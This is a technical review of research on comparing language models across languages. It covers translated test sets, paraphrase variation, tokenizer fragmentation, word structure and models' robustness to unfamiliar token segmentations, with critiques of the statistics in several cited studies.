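The Parliament's records show which language each speaker used, so Mielke and colleagues could test whether translated text is easier to model. They divided the text in each of eight languages into original and translated sentences and estimated a separate difficulty for each set. The original sentences were harder by 0.027 (±0.023), meaning they took just under 3% more bits. But the models had trained mostly on translations, which could explain the difference. When the researchers retrained the models on equal parts of both, the difference practically vanished,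 to −0.004 (±0.022), so translated text was easier only for models that had trained on more of it.

The mismatch works in the other direction too. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small English models on web text that another model had translated from 24 languages, and compared them with a model trained on original English. All of them used the same tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable. With a gigabyte of training text, the model trained on original English had a perplexity of 15.25 on English web pages, and the best of the others, trained on translations from Swedish, had 20.96. That is 12% more total surprisal. On news from the English side of FLORES, the gap between the original-English model and the best of the others was 5%. (The web pages came from the same collection as the original English training text, which probably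 widened the first gap.)

For current models, the size of this effect depends on how much translated text is in the training data, and Kunz notes that the share is especially high for smaller languages. FLORES translations may then be easier for a model than text that native speakers would write, and its score will overstate how well it handles the language as people actually use it. Translation can also make text harder to predict. *EPIC-EuroParl-UdS* (2026), a study of surprisal in translation and interpreting, describes translators as balancing faithfulness to the source against fluency. A very literal translation can have awkward wording that is hard for a model of the target language to predict.

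Because there are effects on both sides, evaluators can't correct a FLORES score by a fixed percentage. They can at least measure the effect with a test set that has originals in several languages, like the Parliament's.

### Different wordings of the same sentence

A sentence can be translated in many ways. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, object that parallel text fixes the meaning but not the wording, while a language model's score depends on the wording. They repeat an invented example from earlier work, in which a Spanish sentence asking whether someone plays chess has a perplexity of 20. Of two acceptable English translations, "Do you know how to play chess" has a perplexity of 22 and "Can you play chess" has 18, so English looks harder than Spanish with the first and easier with the second.

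To measure the problem, Poelman and de Lhoneux took about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions. Two were independent translations, and the other two were paraphrases of those translations, worded as differently as possible. They scored all five versions with small models trained on the Parliament's proceedings. A sentence counted as inconsistent when the English score fell between the lowest and highest German scores, because which language scored higher would then depend on the German version chosen. Between 47% and 52% of the sentences were inconsistent, depending on the score and the model.

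If the English score were a fifth draw from the same distribution as the four German scores, it would fall between the lowest and highest of them 60% of the time. A rate of about half is therefore expected when the two languages' averages differ by less than the usual variation between wordings. This shows that a single sentence is poor evidence for comparing the languages.

The averages were more consistent. English had an average loss per token of 6.91, and the four German sets had between 6.43 and 6.64, so German looked easier with any of them. Poelman and de Lhoneux then regrouped the German sentences, putting the version of each sentence with the lowest loss into one set and the version with the highest loss into another. These sets averaged 5.89 and 7.23, so German looked easier than English with the first set and harder with the second.

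No translator would produce either set by accident, since that would require using the model's own scores to pick the extreme version 2,000 times in a row. The regrouping gives the outer limits of how much wording can affect the scores. Those limits could matter if someone built a test set to favor a particular language.

These experiments used loss per token, bits per character and mean reciprocal rank, all of which divide by something that changes with the wording. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with total surprisal, using their own English and German models and only the two independent translations. They also built an easiest and a hardest German set by choosing between the two. English had a lower total than all four German sets, whereas Poelman and de Lhoneux, using different models, had found English harder than German by loss per token. Rankings by perplexity, loss per token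 and mean reciprocal rank depended on the translation, especially with larger vocabularies.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of sentences, drawing 15 random samples of each size. The order of the languages was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer but settled at around 500, well below the 2,000 or so in FLORES.

Leaving out the paraphrases made the test easier, and Yang and colleagues concede that including them "could indeed change" the result. They defend the choice by arguing that paraphrases don't mean exactly the same thing. "Can you play chess" might be a question about whether a board is available or whether a game would be polite, while "Do you know how to play chess" is about knowing the rules. If the meanings differ, a model need not give the sentences equal probabilities. The argument is sound, but it also applies to translations, as they admit. They claim only that a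 translator has less freedom than someone told to rephrase as much as possible.

The figure of 500 sentences also comes from a pair of languages with a wide gap in difficulty, which shows up even in a small sample. Mielke and colleagues had found German among the hardest languages to predict and English among the easiest. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a gap half as wide would need about four times as many sentences, or roughly the whole of FLORES. Pairs with a smaller gap than that would need more parallel text than FLORES provides.

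Adding more sentences does not remove the effect of a translator's habits, because a translator who always prefers the longer phrase raises the total surprisal by the same proportion in 500 sentences as in 50,000. Mielke and colleagues could estimate this effect because their collection contained 11 German, 11 French and four English Bibles. The difficulty had a standard deviation of about 0.05, or 5% of the total, within German and within French, and 0.02 within English. Bibles differ in style and age more than most translations do. Across four modern English translations of another collection, the standard deviation was 0.01 with byte-pair tokens and 0.03 with characters. The choice of translator could therefore explain a difference of a few percent between two languages, but not why GPT-2's total surprisal is two and a half times as high on Russian as on English.

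## When a tokenizer effect is a measurement error and when it is a real disadvantage

GPT-2's tokenizer cuts the Russian FLORES sentences into more than four times as many tokens as the English ones, and GPT-2 predicts the Russian sentences far worse. It doesn't follow that the tokenizer is to blame. A tokenizer can play three different roles in a result like this:

| Role of the tokenizer | Diagram |
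|---|---|
| Measurement artefact | tokenizer → number of tokens → score (the model stays the same) |
| Intermediate cause | language → tokenizer → longer sequences, less content per context window or poorly learned tokens → worse model → score |
| Sign of a confounder | fragmentation ← scarce training data → worse model → score |

GPT-2 shows all three effects at once. The extra tokens make its perplexity lower on Russian than on English, which is a measurement artefact. They also leave the model with less context, which is a real disadvantage, because its window of 1,024 tokens holds about 41 of the English sentences but only nine of the Russian ones. OpenAI built both the tokenizer and the model from mostly English text, so the tokenizer has few merges for Russian and the model had little Russian to learn from, a shortage that a better tokenizer would not have fixed.

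### What a correction for token counts removes

Correcting for token counts is right when the tokenizer distorts only the score. The three models that predicted the Japanese greeting equally well had very different perplexities, and dividing by characters instead of tokens made their scores equal.

The same kind of correction can hide a real harm. Suppose a model with a context window of 8,000 tokens has to answer questions about a report, and each answer is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The English report takes 6,000 tokens. At the GPT-5 family's token premium of 3.24, the Khmer version takes 19,440, so only 41% of it fits. Even a model that reads Khmer perfectly would find the answer in the text only 41% of the time. An evaluator who "corrected" for this by giving both languages the same number of tokens would shorten the Khmer report until it fitted, and the gap would disappear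 from the results. Khmer speakers would still have the full report to deal with. (The window and the report are invented. Current models have much longer windows, but at this premium any window holds less than a third as much content in Khmer as in English.)

*VerChol* (2026) presents a grammar-based tokenizer for Tamil and reports that it lowers tokens per word from 3.52 to 1.86. That is 47% fewer tokens, so the same context window holds 89% more words, not 47% more text as the paper states.

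Fewer tokens don't always make a better model, because a model has to see a token often enough to learn how to use it. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) gave Tamil the largest share of a tokenizer's training text, and the model's bits per byte on Tamil rose by 0.267. The rise was about half as large when the model's own training text contained no repeats. The researchers suspect there was too little Tamil text for the model to learn the added tokens. The test sentences had the same bytes throughout, so a different denominator cannot explain the rise.

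Statistical controls can hide harm in the same way that equal token counts can. A regression that controls for fragmentation estimates how languages would compare if the tokenizer split them all equally finely. If fragmentation harms the model, the estimate leaves out that harm.

### Fragmentation as a sign of scarce data

*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares fragmentation with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. It fits a separate line for each of ten models on each of five subjects. In all 50 fits, accuracy falls as fragmentation rises. The slope is statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correction for multiple tests. The steepest slope is for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where accuracy is 18.5 percentage points lower for each additional token per word.

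Fifty slopes in the same direction are weaker evidence than they look, because the ten models were tested on the same questions in the same languages. Languages with little text online also tend to have few tokenizer merges and weak models, and Lundin and colleagues say they do not separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce data. If scarce data caused the whole relationship, a tokenizer that used one fewer token per word would not improve model performance.

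DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model and kept the same tokenizer. V3's average accuracy is 34.4 points lower in the African languages than in English, and R1's is 22.9 points lower. So DeepSeek closed a third of the gap without changing the tokenizer, though fragmentation could still be harming both models.

Lundin and colleagues also calculate that twice as many tokens would quadruple the cost of training. This overestimates the cost of ordinary training. The quadratic growth in compute comes from attention, the operation that relates every token in a sequence to the others. Developers normally cut training text into sequences of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens means twice as many sequences and about twice the cost. That is still a real disadvantage, regardless of any effect on accuracy.

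da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, controlled the comparison more tightly. Five models read professional translations of the same articles, but the questions, the reference answers and the models' own answers were always in English. On the harder questions, the average score in 16 languages was 0.078 lower than the English score of 0.456. More fragmented languages had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.455. Controlling for how many digital resources each language has reduced this to 0.100, as one would expect if scarce data were the confounder. With 16 languages, though, the 95% interval around 0.100 runs from roughly −0.4 to +0.6, which leaves room for considerable harm from the tokenizer.

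Even within one model, a tokenizer effect can be a measurement error in one measurement and a real disadvantage in another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* studies a direction in Qwen3-32B's internal activity that is associated with its assistant persona.

This 2026 study finds that a language's share of web text predicts both how strong the direction is and how closely it matches the English one. Part of this relationship could be an artefact, because the method averages activity over tokens, and fragments with little meaning would dilute the average. When a regression includes both web share and fragmentation, web share still predicts both the strength and the match with English. Fragmentation no longer predicts the strength (p = 0.544), but it does predict the match (p = 0.005).

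Arnett and colleagues found that token counts varied widely across languages even with equal amounts of tokenizer training text, so scarce data doesn't fully explain fragmentation. Some of the variation comes from the languages themselves, including how they build words.

### Do models do worse on languages with complex word forms?

The Turkish word *arabaları* consists of *araba* ("car"), a plural ending and a case ending. Linguists call languages that chain endings like this agglutinative. In fusional languages, one ending often expresses several grammatical features at once. The English *-s* in *walks*, for example, marks person, number and tense.

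Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, first confirmed that there was a gap. Their largest analysis used 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages, with training sets matched by number of tokens. Agglutinative languages had worse scores, and word structure still explained some of the variation after they accounted for language family (p = 0.02). They then tested three explanations:

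| Possible cause | Test | Agglutinative | Fusional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizers cut words in the wrong places | Share of tested words cut at a marked boundary, 22 languages | 66.3% | 53.3% |
| Tokenizers are less efficient | Tokens needed for the FLORES sentences | 3.5% more | – |
| Training sets contain less content | Perplexity after adjusting the training sets for byte premium | 143.62 | 132.63 |

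The first result is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. In the second test, token counts did not correlate with perplexity. Arnett and Bergen therefore favour the third explanation.

The adjustment multiplies the size of each training set by the language's byte premium. To match 10 MB of English, a language with a byte premium of 3 needs

$$\text{training bytes} = \text{byte premium} \times 10 \text{ MB} = 30 \text{ MB}$$

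Goldfish, a newer collection of single-language models, uses training sets scaled in this way. Its models for agglutinative languages still have an average perplexity 8% higher, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen conclude that word structure does not make any language harder for a model to learn, and that differences in dataset size account for the gap.

### Which objections hold

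In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) object that too much changed between the older models and Goldfish. The vocabulary grew from 32,000 tokens to 50,000, the tokenizers had more training text, and the set of languages was different, with only three languages appearing in all three tests. The objection holds, because any of these changes could have narrowed the gap.

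They are also right that a non-significant gap is not evidence of no gap. A difference of 11 points with a p-value of 0.077 implies a 95% interval from about −1 to +23, so the true gap could be zero, or agglutinative languages could have perplexities 17% higher. Arnett and Bergen did not test whether the gap shrank, which would be the proper test.

Four Goldfish models, three of them for agglutinative languages, have perplexities above 300, while most of the others are between 110 and 140. If all four were exactly 300, leaving them out would reduce the gap from 11 points to about 8. It would also remove much of the noise, so the smaller gap might be statistically significant.

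Poelman and colleagues found that the code for the efficiency test included every measurement three times. Tripling the data multiplies the test statistic by about √3. Without the copies, the statistic for token counts falls from 2.51 to 1.45 and is no longer significant, so even the 3.5% difference could be due to chance.

That small difference creates a further problem for the dataset explanation. The older models had equal numbers of training *tokens*. If agglutinative languages need at most a few percent more tokens for the same content, their training sets held only a few percent less content. This seems too little to produce the original gap. (Nor is the gap likely to be an artefact of dividing by tokens, since a higher token count would make perplexity look better.)

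The test of where tokenizers cut words is also weak. It checks one boundary per word and ignores unnecessary cuts, so a tokenizer that splits *gathered* into eight single letters gets a perfect score. Poelman and colleagues used more complete annotations for 13 languages and found that neither group consistently did better. Badly placed cuts therefore remain a possible cause.

Another objection, from Poelman and colleagues, is that the byte premium may itself reflect word structure, so adjusting for it could remove the effect under study. This objection applies when the question is whether Turkish does worse under a fixed budget of *bytes*, because the adjustment would remove part of that effect. But a researcher who wants to know whether Turkish is harder to learn from the same amount of *content* should adjust for all the extra bytes, whatever their cause.

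In their proposed experiment, a researcher would train two models for each language with the same tokenizer and design, one on a fixed number of bytes and the other on that number multiplied by the language's byte premium. Comparing the gap between language groups with and without this adjustment would show how much of the gap it explains.

Poelman and colleagues also offer a different explanation, based on how many different tokens can appear next to a given token inside a word. In the European Parliament's proceedings, the average is 2.1 for English and 7.1 for Finnish. More options could make the next token harder to predict. Lithuanian, which is classed as fusional, and Estonian, which is classed as agglutinative, both average 6.3, so sorting languages into these two groups hides a gradual scale. But Poelman and colleagues computed these averages from text and did not check them against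 the scores of trained models.

### Language, data and modelling choices

*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider literature and attributes most of the disparity to developers' choices. The first two columns of the table below summarize the paper's account, and the third relates it to the tokenizer's three roles.

| Source of the difference | How it affects results | Role of the tokenizer |
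|---|---|---|
| Script | More bytes per character, so a fixed budget covers less content | Intermediate cause |
| Word structure | Cuts across meaningful parts, and many rare word forms | Intermediate cause |
| Little text in the training data | Less to learn from | Sign of a confounder |
| Grammar unlike that of the main training languages | Languages sharing one model interfere with each other | None necessarily |
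| Scores per token | Mix the cutting of the text with the quality of prediction | Measurement artefact |

The review does not estimate how much each source contributes. It treats the effect of word structure as dependent on the tokenizer and training budget, so the same feature can hurt a model in one setup and make little difference in another. This fits the evidence better than a fixed ranking of languages by difficulty. However, Shani and colleagues rely on Arnett and Bergen to argue that the effects of word structure, vocabulary and syntax weaken under proper controls, so the objections above also weaken their case.

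If a model learns Turkish as well as English once it gets 20% more text (an invented figure), the result fits two explanations: the original budget was unfair, or Turkish is harder to learn. Blaming the budget makes sense for developers, because they can change it, but it does not show that all languages are equally easy to learn.

Properties of the language do seem to matter in at least one task, translation. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, studied translation into 124 languages. With Meta's NLLB-200 model, features of the target language still predicted quality after the researchers controlled for script and the amount of web text. Only two of 11 measures of word complexity, both reflecting how much information words carry, correlated significantly with quality. The language properties examined in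 the study did not include fragmentation, so they could still affect quality partly through the tokenizer.

It is hard to separate measurement errors from real disadvantages. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained small models on scrambled sentences in ten European languages to see where scrambling raised surprisal most. Scrambling tokens instead of whole words raised surprisal further, especially in the Balto-Slavic and Uralic languages, which tend to have more tokens per word. A researcher who scrambled only tokens could easily have mistaken this extra increase for a difference in how much those languages depend on word order.

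## Experiments that change only how text is cut or encoded

A comparison between two languages changes many things at once. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers can keep the language and content fixed and change only how the text is cut or encoded. Some train several models that differ only in their tokenizers. Others give an already trained model the same text split in unfamiliar ways.

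Retraining a model with a different tokenizer measures the tokenizer's whole effect, including how well the model learns its tokens, how much text it is trained on and how many parameters the vocabulary takes up. Cutting a finished model's input differently shows only how much the model depends on the cuts used in training. A model could depend heavily on those cuts even if its tokenizer is excellent.

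### Fourteen tokenizers in matched models

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 models with the tokenizers of published models, including GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. All 14 have the same architecture, with about a billion parameters excluding those for the vocabulary. They started from the same random weights, including the same initial values for any token shared between vocabularies. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens from the same documents in the same order, 40% of them English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

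The test starts from 40 easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is" from four options. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and wrote altered versions like those that real users might type, with typos or letters from the wrong keyboard. Together with arithmetic and science questions, this makes 4,941 items. The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy on original questions} - \text{accuracy on altered questions}}{\text{accuracy on original questions}}$$

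A fall from 80% to 60% is a relative drop of 25%. The table shows which changes did the most damage and which tokenizers had the smallest and largest drops. (Tekken is Mistral's tokenizer, and ByT5's uses single bytes.)

| Change to the question | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in decorative Unicode styles (English) | 53% | XGLM, 11% | Comma and mBERT, 61% |
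| Added vowel or tone marks (Farsi, Chinese) | 44% | TokenMonster, 33% | Llama 3.2, 55% |
| Wrong keyboard, script or romanization (non-English) | 31% | TokenMonster, 23% | Qwen3, 36% |
| Scientific diagrams and notation (English) | 28% | TokenMonster, 10% | Tekken, 43% |
| Contractions and other word forms (English) | 24% | BLOOM and Comma, 18% | Tekken, 31% |
| Formulas in LaTeX code (English) | 22% | mBERT, 14% | XGLM, 29% |
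| Typos, spacing and scanning errors (non-English) | 21% | TokenMonster, BLOOM and ByT5, 18% | Gemma 2 and Aya, 25% |
| Typos, spacing and scanning errors (English) | 15% | TokenMonster, 10% | Aya, 19% |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes (English) | 11% | ByT5, 4% | Tekken, 18% |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes (non-English) | 8% | TokenMonster, 1% | Gemma 2, 15% |

XGLM's tokenizer does so well on decorative letters because it converts them to ordinary ones before cutting the text. But this means the model never receives the styling and cannot reproduce it.

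TokenMonster's success is more surprising. Its average drop of 17% is the smallest of the 14, even though it has only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English text. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for *hello* with and without a space in front, but TokenMonster merges such variants. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency helps.

The alterations change the text as well as how it is split into tokens. Replacing "week" with "weak" in the question about the number of days in a week made 6 of the 14 models fail, even though each word is a single token. A single model's drop in performance therefore combines the effects of odd text and odd tokens, and only differences between the models are evidence about tokenizers.

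The same caution applies to the larger drops that typos and similar errors cause outside English. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute them to errors that break familiar words into strange pieces. In Turkish, moving one space in *gün sayısı* ("day count") makes mBERT's tokenizer produce *gün*, *s*, *ay* and *ısı*. But the set of errors differs between languages. One Chinese item removes the spaces from romanized text and causes a 53% drop, probably because the models handle romanized Chinese badly even with spaces. Keyboard errors, which are tested in all five languages, cause drops of 18% in English and Italian, 19% in Chinese, 24% in Turkish and 26% in Farsi. The byte-level model has no word tokens to break up, but it still shows a 26% drop in Farsi. These figures are also imprecise because there are only 40 original questions per language.

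### How much of the difference comes from the tokenizer?

A model with a smaller relative drop can still answer fewer altered questions correctly. The TokenMonster model gets 76% of the original questions right, the fewest of the 14 models, while the model with Qwen3's tokenizer gets 88%, the most. Applying each model's average drop gives roughly 63% and 65% on altered questions, so the model with Qwen3's tokenizer is probably slightly ahead despite its larger drop.

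Altıntaş and colleagues also converted Gemma 2's token probabilities into exact byte probabilities. The average drop shrank from 26% to 17%, but accuracy on the original questions fell from 86% to 65%. By the same rough calculation, the converted model would answer about 54% of the altered questions correctly, down from 64%.

Apart from TokenMonster, the tokenizers have average drops between 22% and 27%. Chance could explain much of that range, since three Llama 3.2 models that started from different random weights had drops of 24%, 26% and 27%.

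Training on equal numbers of tokens also meant training on different amounts of text, with 100 GB for the byte-level model and 477 GB for the model with XGLM's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues defend this choice because developers also budget in tokens, and because equal text would mean different numbers of training steps. As a check, they trained four models on identical text. With equal tokens, the drop was 22% for the model with Comma's tokenizer and 26% for the other three. With equal text, it was 24% for Comma's and between 23% and 25% for the others, so Comma's advantage disappeared.

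They conclude that tokenizer design is "the dominant factor" in robustness, ahead of model size and training, but their own figures are evidence against this. The matched model with Qwen3's tokenizer has a drop of 26%, while the released Qwen3 base models, which use the same tokenizer but had far more training, have drops of 11% to 17%. The difference between the matched model and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is larger than the difference between the worst and best of the 14 tokenizers.

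The controlled test of model size used only one tokenizer, Llama 3.2's. The average drop was 26% at 300 million and at one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. Most of the improvement was on typos and similar errors, where the drop in English fell from 20% for the smallest model to 9% for the largest. The weakness therefore persists in a larger model, but this test can't establish whether the differences between tokenizers also persist.

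### Scores on ordinary tests

*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 14 models on standard benchmarks without deliberate errors. In each language, the best model's average score was between 3.4 and 8.0 percentage points higher than the worst model's.

Some of the difference in scores may be due to model size. Every token needs its own parameters, so the models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. Larger vocabularies tended to go with better scores, though after correction for multiple tests the link was significant only in Italian. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma 2 tokenizers all have about 250,000 tokens, yet the models that use them are spread across the ranking.

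Lopardo and colleagues also trained 100 smaller models, each on just one language (English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic or Vietnamese). They scaled the training text by each language's byte premium to keep the amount of content similar, and varied the vocabulary's size and how it was built. Average scores differed between tokenizers by 1.7 to 3.8 points, depending on the language.

Adding 45 older English models brought the total to 159. Lopardo and colleagues compared the models' scores with 29 measurements of their tokenizers, including tokens per word, and none predicted performance reliably across tasks, languages and groups of models. The strongest overall correlation was 0.27, for the number of tokens that begin with a space. Almost every measurement correlated positively with scores on one task and negatively with scores on another. After accounting for model size, no measurement explained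 more than an additional 1.5% of the variance.

This is evidence against the idea that a tokenizer harms a model in proportion to how finely it cuts words. The evidence is limited because many of these small models scored close to chance on several tasks, which left little room for their scores to differ. The tokenizers clearly made a difference, but token counts did not predict which would do best.

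*Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer pattern when models had to produce other languages. The study trained models of about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters on mostly English web text, using six tokenizers. The choice of tokenizer had little consistent effect on English tasks. Average scores on reasoning questions ranged only from 48.0 to 49.2 for the small models and from 54.7 to 56.3 for the large ones. In summarizing English news, the ranking of the small models did not predict the ranking of the large ones.

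Lotz and colleagues then trained the models further to translate between English and Czech, German, Russian and Chinese. The scores below come from an automatic measure of translation errors, so lower is better:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | 350 million | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 256,000 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32,000 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Falcon | 65,000 | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
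| GPT-NeoX | 50,000 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 14.5 | 9.6 |

The tokenizers rank almost the same at both model sizes, with only Falcon and GPT-4 changing places. The small model with the tokenizer of Aya 23, a multilingual model, beats the large model with GPT-2's tokenizer. That small model is labeled "350 million", but its large vocabulary brings the total to 566 million parameters. The second-best tokenizer, which Lotz and colleagues class as English-centric, has the smallest vocabulary of the six, so a large vocabulary isn't essential.

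The gap between the best and worst tokenizers shrinks from 5.8 points to 2.8 as the models get larger. Among the large models, it is 3.9 points for translating out of English and 1.7 for translating into it, so a poor tokenizer does more harm when the model has to write the other language. These models were also trained in an unusual way, with most of the text in other languages coming in the final stage. A model trained on plenty of Russian from the start might have done better with GPT-2's tokenizer. Lotz and colleagues trained each model once, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance.

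They proposed several new measurements for choosing a tokenizer, based on how closely its token frequencies follow the typical pattern of word frequencies in natural language. These predicted the translation results fairly well. Lopardo and colleagues later included them among the 29 measurements they tested and found that they did not generalize to other models and tasks.

### A more even encoding

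Changing the tokenizer's vocabulary still leaves UTF-8 underneath, with its one byte for an English letter and three for a Thai one. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, changed that layer. Their method uses UTF-16, an alternative encoding that stores most characters in two bytes, but only where this saves space:

| Characters | UTF-8 | UTF-16 | Mixed encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
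| Unaccented Latin letters | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cyrillic, Arabic, Hebrew | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Devanagari, Thai, most Chinese characters | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Most emoji | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The three-byte characters can shrink because UTF-8 uses 8 of their 24 bits to mark where each character starts, and the other 16 bits fit into two bytes. "GPU性能", the Chinese for "GPU performance", takes 9 bytes in UTF-8, 10 in UTF-16 and 7 in the mixed encoding.

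Decoding the text requires knowing which encoding each byte came from, so Kim and Jung use two separate sets of 256 symbols, one for each encoding, and start byte-pair merging from all 512. The second set takes up 256 places in the vocabulary that merged tokens could otherwise have used.

One experiment compared pairs of tokenizers built from the same text in 101 languages by counting tokens in the FLORES sentences. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the average sentence in Santali fell from 341 tokens to 223, while English stayed at 31, so Santali's token premium over English fell from 11.0 to 7.2. Across the languages, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all values are equal, fell by 9%. The benefit shrinks as vocabularies grow, because merges then cover more of the extra bytes. With a vocabulary of 256,000, the coefficient fell by only 2%.

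Using UTF-16 for everything reduced the inequality further, but part of that reduction came from raising the English count from 31 tokens per sentence to 41.

A more even encoding did not measurably narrow the gaps in test scores. Kim and Jung trained pairs of language models that differed only in the tokenizer. These are the average scores for the multilingual tests, from models with 182 million parameters:

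| Test | Guessing | UTF-8 | Mixed encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 33.3% | 34.3% | 34.4% |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 25.0% | 24.8% | 23.7% |
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 50.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |

Both models score close to chance, so these tests could hardly have detected a benefit. The spread in bits per byte across languages was slightly smaller with the mixed encoding in one training run, but almost the same when averaged over three. Larger pairs of models, up to 1.3 billion parameters, also showed small and inconsistent differences. None of the training languages use most of the scripts with the biggest savings, so the models had little chance to learn those scripts under either encoding. Kim and Jung do not claim that their method makes models more equal in quality.

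Shorter sequences are still an advantage in themselves. With the new encoding, a fixed-size context window holds 53% more Santali text. Models that read single bytes benefit in more languages, since their inputs shrink by 29% to 33% in all 39 FLORES languages written mostly in three-byte characters.

None of these retraining experiments compares tokenizers in a model with more than 3.2 billion parameters. Lotz and colleagues found smaller gaps between tokenizers in their larger models, which suggests that size helps compensate for a poor tokenizer. But they tested only two sizes, too few to show whether the gap would eventually close.

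### Cutting a finished model's input differently

Experiments on already trained models take much less compute, so researchers can use larger models. These experiments replace the canonical segmentation with a non-canonical one, meaning any other sequence of tokens that spells the same text. A model that depended only on the text would respond the same way to every segmentation. Earlier work found that models come close to this in English.

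*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tests whether this holds in 27 languages, on six tasks that include school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. It cuts the whole question, including the instructions and answer options, either into single characters or by a segmentation picked at random, with every valid one equally likely.

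To give every segmentation an equal chance, the program counts how many start with each possible first token and chooses the first token in proportion to those counts. In the earlier example, two of the four segmentations of *cab* start with *c*, so the program chooses *c* half the time, and *ca* and *cab* a quarter of the time each. It then repeats the calculation for the rest of the word. For a long text, this usually produces many more tokens than the canonical segmentation, because a text can be cut into many short pieces in far more ways than into a few long ones.

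| Model | Average score, canonical | Relative drop, random cuts | Relative drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's average score falls from about 64 to 49 when the questions are split into tokens at random, although every character stays the same. Llama and Qwen have similar scores with canonical tokenization, so general ability does not explain why Llama loses twice as much as Qwen. The cause could be their tokenizers or their training, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

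Ghosh and Jyothi also report that larger models are less sensitive. In the Qwen3 family, random cuts lowered mathematics scores by 21% at 4 billion parameters, 20% at 8 billion and 16% at 14 billion, the largest size they tested. On multiple-choice questions, the smallest model often ignored the required answer format, which made its results useless.

These unfamiliar cuts can occur in practice when developers remove tokens from a trained model's vocabulary or replace its tokenizer, or when an attacker chooses such cuts to get past the model's safeguards.

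### The link with fragmentation

According to Ghosh and Jyothi, languages with more tokens per word are more sensitive to non-canonical cuts. Their regression is narrower because it compares questions within one language. It predicts whether a model answers a science question correctly after random cutting, based on the question's tokens per word and whether the model answered it correctly with canonical cuts.

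Each additional token per word multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.33 in English, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.86 in Italian and 0.87 in Basque. A full extra token per word is a large difference in English, where the average is well below two, so the effect between typical questions is much smaller. Questions with many tokens per word also tend to contain rare words, which may be harder to recognize in any unfamiliar form. Fragmentation can also be a sign of scarce training data, which complicates the comparison between languages.

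Finer cuts generally did more damage, but they also made the input longer. To separate the two, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science test using only segmentations within 5% of the canonical length. Some results for the slightly longer ones:

| Language | Canonical | Different cuts, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| French | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 |
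| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| Basque | 45.6 | 41.1 |

They write that the loss "largely persists". It does in Hungarian and Arabic, but the average loss over all 24 languages is just under 3 percentage points. Unrestricted random cuts lowered each of the three models' scores by at least 6.5 points on the same test. Unfamiliar boundaries therefore reduce accuracy even without extra length, but most of the loss occurs only when the text is also cut more finely. A segmentation of nearly canonical length may also keep many of the usual tokens, so this test can't show exactly how much of the additional loss from unrestricted cuts is due to length.

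### Training on many segmentations

If the problem is unfamiliarity, training a model on more segmentations should help. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B further on 1,116 English science questions using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. In the most successful version, they trained the model on 30 copies of each question. Three copies had the canonical cuts, three were split into single characters, and the other 24 were cut into between about one and three times the canonical number of tokens. They trained a comparison model on 30 canonical copies of each question.

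| Training | Canonical | Random cuts | Single characters | Relative drop, random cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 | 9.4% |
| 30 copies with varied cuts | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 8.6% |

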